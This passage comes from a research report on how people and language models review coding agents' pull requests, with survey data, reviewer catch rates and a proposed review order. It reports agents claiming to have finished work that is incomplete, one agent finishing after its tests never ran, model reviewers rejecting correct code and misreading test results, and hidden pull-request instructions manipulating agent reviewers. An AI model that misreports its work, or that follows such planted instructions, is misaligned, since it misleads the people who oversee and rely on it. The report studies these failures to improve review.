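Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, counted the reviews recorded on GitHub for 33,596 agent-written pull requests. For a fairer comparison with human work, they also looked only at repositories that had pull requests of both kinds:

| | Agent-written, all repositories | Agent-written, shared repositories | Human-written, shared repositories |
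|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| Share with a recorded review | 39% | 71% | 65% |
| Of those, reviewed only by agents | 59% | 58% | 53% |
| Of those, reviewed only by humans | 10% | 8% | 25% |
| Of those, reviewed by both | 31% | 34% | 22% |
| Share of all pull requests with a human taking part | 16% | 30% | 31% |

In the shared repositories, people took part in reviews about equally often whether a person or an agent had written the change, but they were much less likely to be the only reviewers when an agent had written it. The shared repositories aren't typical, though. Subtracting them from the total leaves 23,980 agent-written pull requests, of which only 26 per cent had a recorded review and 10 per cent had a human taking part.

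A pull request without comments may still have been read carefully. A maintainer can read the diff, find no problems and merge it without commenting, or the person who gave the agent its task can check the result before submitting it. Duma and colleagues counted every pull request without comments as unreviewed because they could not tell which ones had been read.

Comments are also poor evidence of what a person checked. The researchers sorted human comments using text patterns, and their "human review" category includes remarks such as "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me) as well as detailed criticism. Instructions to agents are a separate category, which made up 26 per cent of human comments on agent-written changes and 2 per cent on human-written ones. Someone who writes "@copilot fix the missing refund after a jam" has found an omission, but the comment would count as an instruction.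 The share of "human review" comments could therefore overstate or understate how closely people checked the changes.

### What reviewers say they check

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 practitioners from 31 countries the same questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. Nearly four fifths had reviewed at least ten of the latter. These answers matter most for omissions:

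| Answer | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Approves mainly after reasoning through all critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Approves mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Blocks approval if part of the change remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Runs or inspects tests to verify difficult logic | 52.1% | 65.0% |
| Wants a clear statement of intent and constraints up front | 70.3% | 47.7% |
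| Stops reviewing if ownership is unclear | 14.6% | 29.3% |

Respondents used tests more often to investigate AI-written code, but were less willing to approve it on the basis of tests. This is sensible for omissions, because a person who goes through the critical cases may think of one that the agent neither handled nor tested.

The lower demand for a statement of intent is less encouraging, because respondents still need to know what a change is for, even if they may have good reason to distrust its description. They also said that when code was AI-written, they spent relatively less time understanding intent from the description and more time running the code. Of the 158 people who explained why AI-written changes were harder to approve, 40.5 per cent mentioned missing project context, including undocumented constraints and business rules.

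Many reviewers postpone or skip AI-written pull requests. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked respondents what makes them do so. The most common answer was a vague or generic description (64.9 per cent), followed by a very large, undivided change and missing tests for changed behaviour (51.0 per cent each), then unfamiliar code without context or rationale (46.4 per cent). Only 8.4 per cent said they tried to review everything regardless. Before starting, 66.5 per cent wanted the automated checks or tests to pass, and 41.8 per cent wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code.

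These conditions screen out pull requests that visibly lack a test or an explanation. A small change with a fluent description and passing tests would meet most of the conditions even if the code never restored the balance after a jam.

Passing checks was not enough for every kind of change. If a refactoring claimed to leave behaviour unchanged and passed its checks, 52.3 per cent of respondents were likely to accept it without further explanation from a human, but only 19.7 per cent from an AI. More respondents, 61.5 per cent, would accept added tests from an AI.

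The two papers evidently report the same survey, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. The question about human-written code always came first, which may have encouraged people to answer the second question more strictly. People may also describe a more careful review than they usually carry out. The repository data can't show whether they do, because a reviewer who reasons through every critical case and then approves without comment leaves the same record as one who never opened the diff.

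### How many omissions get through

These data are not enough to calculate what share of omissions human reviewers fail to report. That would require a set of human-reviewed changes, a list of what each change lacked, and a record of which omissions the reviewers reported. Gong and colleagues identified which descriptions were wrong, but not what else was missing from the code. The test-based audits identified faulty patches that no human reviewer had necessarily seen. Duma and colleagues recorded who commented, but didn't assess whether the comments were right or what they missed.

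METR's design comes closest, because maintainers made real judgements on patches that others could test further. Researchers could take patches that passed the original tests but failed stronger ones because behaviour was missing, and mix them with sound patches for maintainers to review. The share of incomplete patches that maintainers accepted would be a first estimate, but it would cover only omissions that somebody had thought to test for, so the true share could be higher.

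## Whether inspection reading works on agent-written changes

Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which people or models used a checklist, perspective-based reading (PBR) or test-first reading on a coding agent's changes, so whether these techniques transfer is untested. We can still ask whether the conditions they relied on hold for such changes. In an inspection, readers could compare the work with a reference document, question the author, read slowly, divide the reading among several perspectives, and build something from the document.

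### The task as a reference document

Unlike a human programmer, who may start from a conversation, a coding agent needs written instructions, so in principle every change it makes has a document to check it against. But the instructions are usually much shorter than a specification and can leave out important cases, such as the partial payout after a jam. Some agents write a plan before they code, but the plan and the agent's description of its change will probably omit the same cases as the code.

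Reviewers don't always use the instructions even when they have them. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software engineers as they reviewed four short Python files. Labels marked some passages as the output of an AI tool and quoted the prompt behind them, although people had written all the code. Fourteen engineers said they had used the prompt. Five treated it as a requirement and checked the code against it, seven read it as documentation, and two did both, so only 7 of the 32 made the comparison that can expose an omission. Each prompt covered just a few lines, so some reviewers may have thought it wasn't worth checking.

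People report a higher rate when asked directly. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, and 63 per cent said they compare the output with the requirements. The respondents had good reason to check, since 41 per cent said they often saw agents claim to have finished when parts were missing or broken.

### Questions to the author

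Fagan's inspection teams included the designer, so reviewers could ask what the design was meant to do. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) argues that a reviewer can't question a language model about its intent in the same way, and that the transcript of its reasoning may be confabulated, giving plausible reasons that don't explain how the code came about.

A reviewer can ask the agent what happens when the notes jam halfway. Suppose it replies that another module handles it. A human author who gave that answer would probably be remembering something, but when an agent gives it, the reviewer should ask for the line of code, or for a test that shows the behaviour, before believing it.

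Agents' accounts of their own work can be useful. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, found that agents' self-reports revealed 19 of 24 omissions that the researchers had injected. They point out that this depends on the agent being honest. Self-reports also can't help with a case the agent never considered, and then it is better to ask whoever set the task. For example, only the bank can decide how much to restore after a partial payout.

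### Reading rate

Reviewers have more code to read than they did in 1976, but they read no faster. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69 per cent of respondents agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the code agents produce, and 55 per cent found it difficult to review large changes or changes to several files.

The engineers in the eye-tracking experiment had up to 10 minutes for each file. The files averaged 77 lines, and inspecting that many at Fagan's rate of 150 lines an hour would take about half an hour. The engineers looked longer at passages with an AI label, by as much as 60 per cent for one complex function. But their eyes moved across the code in jumps of the same length as before, which Khojah and colleagues interpret as a sign that they were reading no more thoroughly, though several participants believed they had been. The researchers had planted faults in the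 files but didn't measure how many the engineers found, so it isn't known whether the extra time helped them find more.

For omissions, what a reviewer compares the diff with probably matters more than how long they spend reading it. Reading `withdraw` more slowly won't reveal the missing rule about jams. If a team can't inspect every line, it could spend its time on the task description, which is nearly always shorter than the change. This is a guess, since nobody has compared an hour spent on the description with an hour spent on the diff.

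### Perspectives

A project can easily run the same model several times with different instructions, once as a tester and once as a maintainer. The nearest published attempt is *Development of Automated Software Design Document Review Methods Using Large Language Models* (2025), which has a model review design documents, not code, from 11 "perspectives" drawn up with experienced project managers. These perspectives are kinds of check, such as whether a design is feasible, so the method is closer to a checklist than to PBR.

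Human readers found much the same defects whichever role they took, so the case for assigning perspectives was already weak. It may be weaker for a single model in several roles, because even different models often make the same mistakes.

Twelve of the 32 engineers said they change what they look for in a review when they think a model wrote the code. Those who trusted AI more tended to look for poor style and inconsistency, and those who trusted it less checked the logic. Neither habit involves looking for behaviour that is missing altogether.

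### Omissions in agents' patches

The evidence is better on whether a reviewer benefits from building something, such as a test. It comes from a study by Guo and colleagues of when a weaker model can judge a stronger agent's patch. They collected 154 attempts by GPT-5.4 to resolve SWE-bench issues in ten Python projects. The benchmark's official tests showed that 101 were defective. The researchers classed 76 of these as omissions and 9 as regressions, which break something that used to work. The other 16 contained no code changes.

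A defect rate of two thirds is probably higher than users of a commercial agent would see, because GPT-5.4 had only 12 turns per issue and a minimal set of tools. (Claude Sonnet 5, under the same limit, submitted nothing for 97 of its 120 issues.)

The reviewers were six models, from Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters to GPT-4.1. Each was smaller than GPT-5.4 or from an earlier generation, and all were well behind the best models of late 2026. No people took part. Each model voted five times on each patch, choosing accept, reject or uncertain, and the majority decided. The researchers measured each reviewer's catch rate (the share of defective patches it rejected) and over-rejection (the share of acceptable patches it rejected).

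With only the issue and the diff, reviewers missed most defects. In a design set of 32 attempts, which the researchers used to develop their methods, Llama-3.1 accepted all nine omissions. GPT-4.1's catch rate was 27 per cent, which seems to be 3 of all 11 defects in the set, because no whole number out of nine gives 27 per cent. Even with the full record of the agent's work, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen-2.5 caught just 17 per cent of omissions.

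The models caught far more faulty patches when a note named what was missing. The test used 15 patches, each made by deleting one branch from a correct patch so that the code still ran. GPT-4.1 caught 53 per cent of them without the note and Llama-3.1 caught 7 per cent, but both caught all of them with it. An empty section in the same format didn't have this effect, so the note's content made the difference. However, all 15 patches were faulty, so a reviewer that believed any such note would also have scored 100 per cent. The result therefore doesn't show that the models checked whether the note was true.

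Their results on real patches suggest that they often didn't. The researchers gave the reviewers structured evidence, which a program compiled from the patch and the agent's record. It listed the changed code, the requirements, warnings and possible omissions, and nobody had checked whether any of the warnings were right. The reviewers then judged 122 attempts that the researchers had kept out of the design set, once with this evidence and once with the results of the official tests:

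| Reviewer | Catch, structured evidence | Over-rejection, structured evidence | Catch, official results | Over-rejection, official results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 (8B) | 70% | 75% | 98% | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5 (32B) | 69% | 66% | 96% | 9% |
| Qwen-2.5 (72B) | 43% | 44% | 91% | 47% |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 51% | 41% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3 (235B) | 28% | 19% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 62% | 100% | 0% |

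When given structured evidence, all the reviewers rejected acceptable patches almost as often as defective ones, so their verdicts were nearly useless. The warnings made some reviewers stricter but no better at telling good patches from bad.

The official test results removed most of the reviewers' errors, but the same tests had determined which patches counted as defective, so the reviewers were effectively given the answers. Guo and colleagues therefore call this an upper bound. Even with these results, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen rejected 47 per cent of the acceptable patches, often stating that tests had failed while quoting a line showing they had passed.

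### What a tester would have tried

One of GPT-5.4's patches shows what a tester's perspective could contribute. Django is a framework for building websites, and its `isnull` lookup finds database records in which a field is empty, or isn't. Programmers are supposed to give it `True` or `False`, and the issue was that it should reject anything else. The agent added this guard:

```python
if self.rhs not in (True, False):
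    raise ValueError(...)
```

It looks right. But Python treats the number 1 as equal to `True` and 0 as equal to `False`, and `in` tests for equality. A tester who divides the possible inputs into booleans and everything else might try these:

| Value | Required result | Result with the patch |
|---|---|---|
| `True` | Accept | Accept |
| `False` | Accept | Accept |
| `"yes"` | Error | Error |
| `2` | Error | Error |
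| `1` | Error | Accept |
| `0` | Error | Accept |

A tester who tries only one wrong value and happens to pick "yes" will approve the patch. Someone who asks which wrong values a programmer is most likely to use will probably try 1 and 0, because many databases store true and false that way. A reviewer in the user's role might also think of 1 and 0 by asking which existing programs the new error would affect.

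The agent's patch included a test that called the lookup with 1 and expected an error. Running the test would have exposed the defect, but it never ran. The testing tool reported that it had collected zero tests, and the agent finished anyway.

Tracing the test by hand, as the Bosch testers did with theirs, might not have been enough. A reader who doesn't know that 1 equals `True` in Python would expect the guard to raise an error and be satisfied. Reading from the tester's perspective suggests the input, but in this case someone has to run it to see what the code does.

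Llama-3.1 accepted this patch in all five votes when it had only the diff. With structured evidence, it rejected the patch in all five, and one of the notes mentioned that the comparison can be surprising for 0 and 1. But it also rejected about three quarters of the acceptable patches with structured evidence, so it deserves little credit for rejecting this one.

Guo and colleagues class the defect as an omission because the code does not reject 1. Under this report's definition it is a commission defect, because the natural repair changes the condition. Their 76 omissions probably include other wrong conditions like this one, so the share of true omissions among the defective patches is uncertain.

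### A review without the official tests

Nobody has the official tests when reviewing a new change, so Guo and colleagues also built a sequence of checks that doesn't need them:

1. If the patch is empty, reject it.
2. If the patch has introduced an error that a program can find without running the code, such as an undefined name, reject it.
3. Have a model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) write a test from the issue and the patch, and run it on the old code. If it doesn't fail there because the requested behaviour is missing, discard it. Otherwise run it on the patched code, then accept the patch if the test passes and reject it if the test fails.
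4. If there is still no decision, let Llama-3.1 vote five times, with the option of remaining uncertain.

They tried this once on 121 of the attempts outside the design set. It caught 76 per cent of the defective patches and rejected 66 per cent of the acceptable ones. The published rates imply these counts:

| | Rejected | Accepted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 defective | 68 | 15 | 6 |
| 32 acceptable | 21 | 4 | 7 |

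Only 4 of the 19 patches the system accepted were acceptable. It was wrong in a third of its decisions, whereas a rule that rejected every patch would have been wrong in 26 per cent. The researchers describe the system as a stress test and don't recommend using it. Results were similar on 59 attempts by Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a catch rate of 80 per cent and an over-rejection rate of 67 per cent.

Most of the false rejections, 19 of 21, came from the votes in the last step. But the generated tests weren't very informative either. Of the patches that failed one, 82 per cent were defective. Of those that passed one, only 30 per cent were acceptable, and about 30 per cent of all the non-empty patches were acceptable anyway. A pass therefore told the researchers almost nothing. (At most 22 patches got a decision from a generated test, so both percentages are rough.)

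The problem was what the generated tests checked. For one Django patch, the test covered only part of the required behaviour, so the patch passed it but failed the official tests because another part was missing. For another, the test checked for something the issue didn't require, so both the agent's patch and the developers' own fix failed. A human tester working from an incomplete reference can go wrong in the same two ways. It is not known whether a person who knows the project would write better tests.

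The researchers also let GPT-4.1 read files and run commands itself on 40 of these attempts. It reached a decision on only 55 per cent of them, and 36 per cent of those decisions were wrong, compared with 46 per cent for the sequence of checks on the same 40. It ran less than one command per patch on average, so this was a weak test of what a reviewer that runs code can do.

### Models that reject correct code

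Over-rejection also occurs with code other than agents' patches. In *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, Jin and Chen (2025) gave three models short programming tasks with correct solutions and asked whether the code met the requirement. On the HumanEval tasks, GPT-4o accepted 52 per cent of the correct solutions, but 11 per cent when it also had to explain its verdict and propose a fix.

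Their follow-up added a buggy version of each program, which makes it possible to see both kinds of error. These are the results on HumanEval from Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*:

| The model had to give | GPT-4o, correct code rejected | GPT-4o, buggy code accepted | Claude Sonnet 4.5, correct code rejected | Claude Sonnet 4.5, buggy code accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
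| A verdict | 26% | 2.4% | 26% | 2.4% |
| A verdict and an explanation | 59% | 0% | 34% | 1.2% |
| A verdict, an explanation and a fix | 73% | 0% | 36% | 0.6% |

Asking for more made both models stricter. For GPT-4o, this prevented 4 wrong acceptances but caused 77 extra wrong rejections. GPT-4o's 26 per cent is also well below the 48 per cent implied by the earlier experiment for much the same question, so the exact rates evidently depend on details of the set-up.

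When the five models in the follow-up rejected correct code, about 14 per cent of their explanations cited a requirement that the task didn't contain, and nearly half claimed a fault in the logic, often a missing step. When a model correctly rejected a buggy program, its explanation named the right type of bug 81 per cent of the time if the bug was missing logic, more often than for any other type. This is weaker evidence that models can identify omissions than it seems, because a model that habitually reports missing logic will be right whenever logic is missing. Jin and Chen give an example in which a model reported missing logic when the actual fault was a wrong value.

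The 2025 experiment also contains the nearest thing to a test of reading from the requirements to the code. The model first listed everything the requirement obliged the program to do, then checked the code against each item. This raised the share of correct programs it recognised in seven of nine comparisons with simply asking for a verdict. On HumanEval, GPT-4o's share rose from 52 to 72 per cent. It reached 85 per cent when the model described the required and actual behaviour separately, then compared them. Both methods resemble those of human inspectors. However, this experiment used only correct programs, so a model that approved everything would have scored 100 per cent. The results show that listing obligations usually reduces false alarms, but not whether it helps a model notice an obligation that the code doesn't meet.

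The follow-up tries a different remedy and runs the model's proposed fix. If the original program passes the tests and the fix either leaves its behaviour unchanged or breaks it, the rejection was a mistake. Across the five models, this cut wrong rejections on HumanEval from an average of 55 to 16 per cent, but slightly increased wrong acceptances for most of them. The tests included the benchmark's own, so the benefit would probably be smaller for a change that has no reliable tests yet.

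### The case for ending human review

Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that projects should stop requiring people to review code, except in special cases. He claims that agents can serve every purpose of review, including finding defects and spreading knowledge, at lower cost. He considers it unworkable to have agents write code for people to review, because people approve whatever looks plausible and the review queue grows with the agents' output. He also argues that the time people spend on review, which he puts at 10 to 15 per cent of working hours in large organisations, now costs more than the defects they find are worth.

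His point about plausible code is serious. Human readers missed many omissions long before agents existed, and 51 per cent of Wu and colleagues' respondents found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking agent code. But he presents no new data, and the evidence he cites is mainly about writing code. A model that can write a patch may still be poor at judging one. He also relies on the rise in SWE-bench scores to over 70 per cent by late 2025, and audits have since found that many of the patches behind such scores are wrong.

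He answers several objections himself. Because a model may silently approve a defect, he proposes requiring several independent agents to agree before a change goes in. But models' errors are correlated, so the agents may all overlook the same omission. Requiring agreement also increases false alarms. If three independent reviewers each reject 26 per cent of correct code, only about 40 per cent of correct changes will get all three approvals. He also suggests that agents should learn to say when they don't know, which would help only if they could recognise when they don't. He concedes that no defence fully prevents hidden instructions in a pull request from manipulating the agent reviewing it.

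He answers the objection that people are needed to protect a system's architecture by saying that they should do this in design reviews, since pull request reviewers mostly comment on surface problems anyway. He would similarly leave ethics to requirements work and monitoring after release. Both replies depend on somebody doing that work carefully.

The most important part of his paper for omissions is the list of exceptions where he would keep human oversight: major architectural decisions, critical code in regulated systems, and changes that depend on requirements no agent has seen. The partial payout is an example of the last. But somebody has to realise that an unwritten requirement exists before sending the change to a person, and realising this is most of the work of finding the omission.

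*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people supervise the agents that do the reviewing and keep the main decisions. It cites a finding that reviewers with AI help reported more minor issues but no more serious defects. This paper, too, is a proposal without an experiment. Both sides need a study that gives people and current models the same agent-written changes and counts the omissions each group misses, but nobody has done one yet.

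### An order for reviewing a change

The evidence suggests the following order for a person reviewing an agent's change. Nobody has tested the whole sequence or measured how long it takes.

1. **Check that the change isn't empty and that its tests actually ran.** Tested in part. From the diff alone, Llama-3.1 accepted 64 of 137 empty submissions, which a one-line rule would reject. Checking that the tests ran is inferred from the `isnull` patch.
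2. **Before opening the diff, list what the task requires, then add what should happen if each step fails.** Inferred. Human readers did well with procedures that included a step like this, but on human-written designs and code. With models, listing the obligations has only been shown to reduce false alarms.
3. **Ask a model what the list lacks, and treat its answers as questions.** Inferred. Reviewers did much better when a note correctly named the missing item, and unchecked warnings made them reject good work.
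4. **Write a test for each important item, using the inputs most likely to be confused with valid ones. If the expected result isn't clear, ask whoever set the task.** Inferred for human reviewers.
5. **Run the tests on the old code and the new.** Tested, but only with tests that a model wrote. A test of new behaviour should fail on the old code. If it still fails on the new code, check that the task really requires what it demands before rejecting the change. If it passes, keep looking.
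6. **Read the diff with the list beside it, and look specifically for missing checks and ignored errors.** Tested on human-written code only. In the experiment by Braz and colleagues, an instruction to focus on security greatly improved detection of vulnerabilities, and Spadini and colleagues found that an example of an unusual bug helped reviewers find another like it.

Suppose a customer with a balance of 100 asks for 50 in tens, and the dispenser jams after three notes. The reviewer should find this case in the second step, when asking what happens if the payout fails, because a payout can fail partway. In the fourth step the reviewer tries to write the test and needs a final balance. It is 70 if the bank charges for the notes that came out and 100 if it cancels the whole withdrawal. The reviewer can't determine which is right from the diff or by asking the agent, and so has to ask the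 bank.
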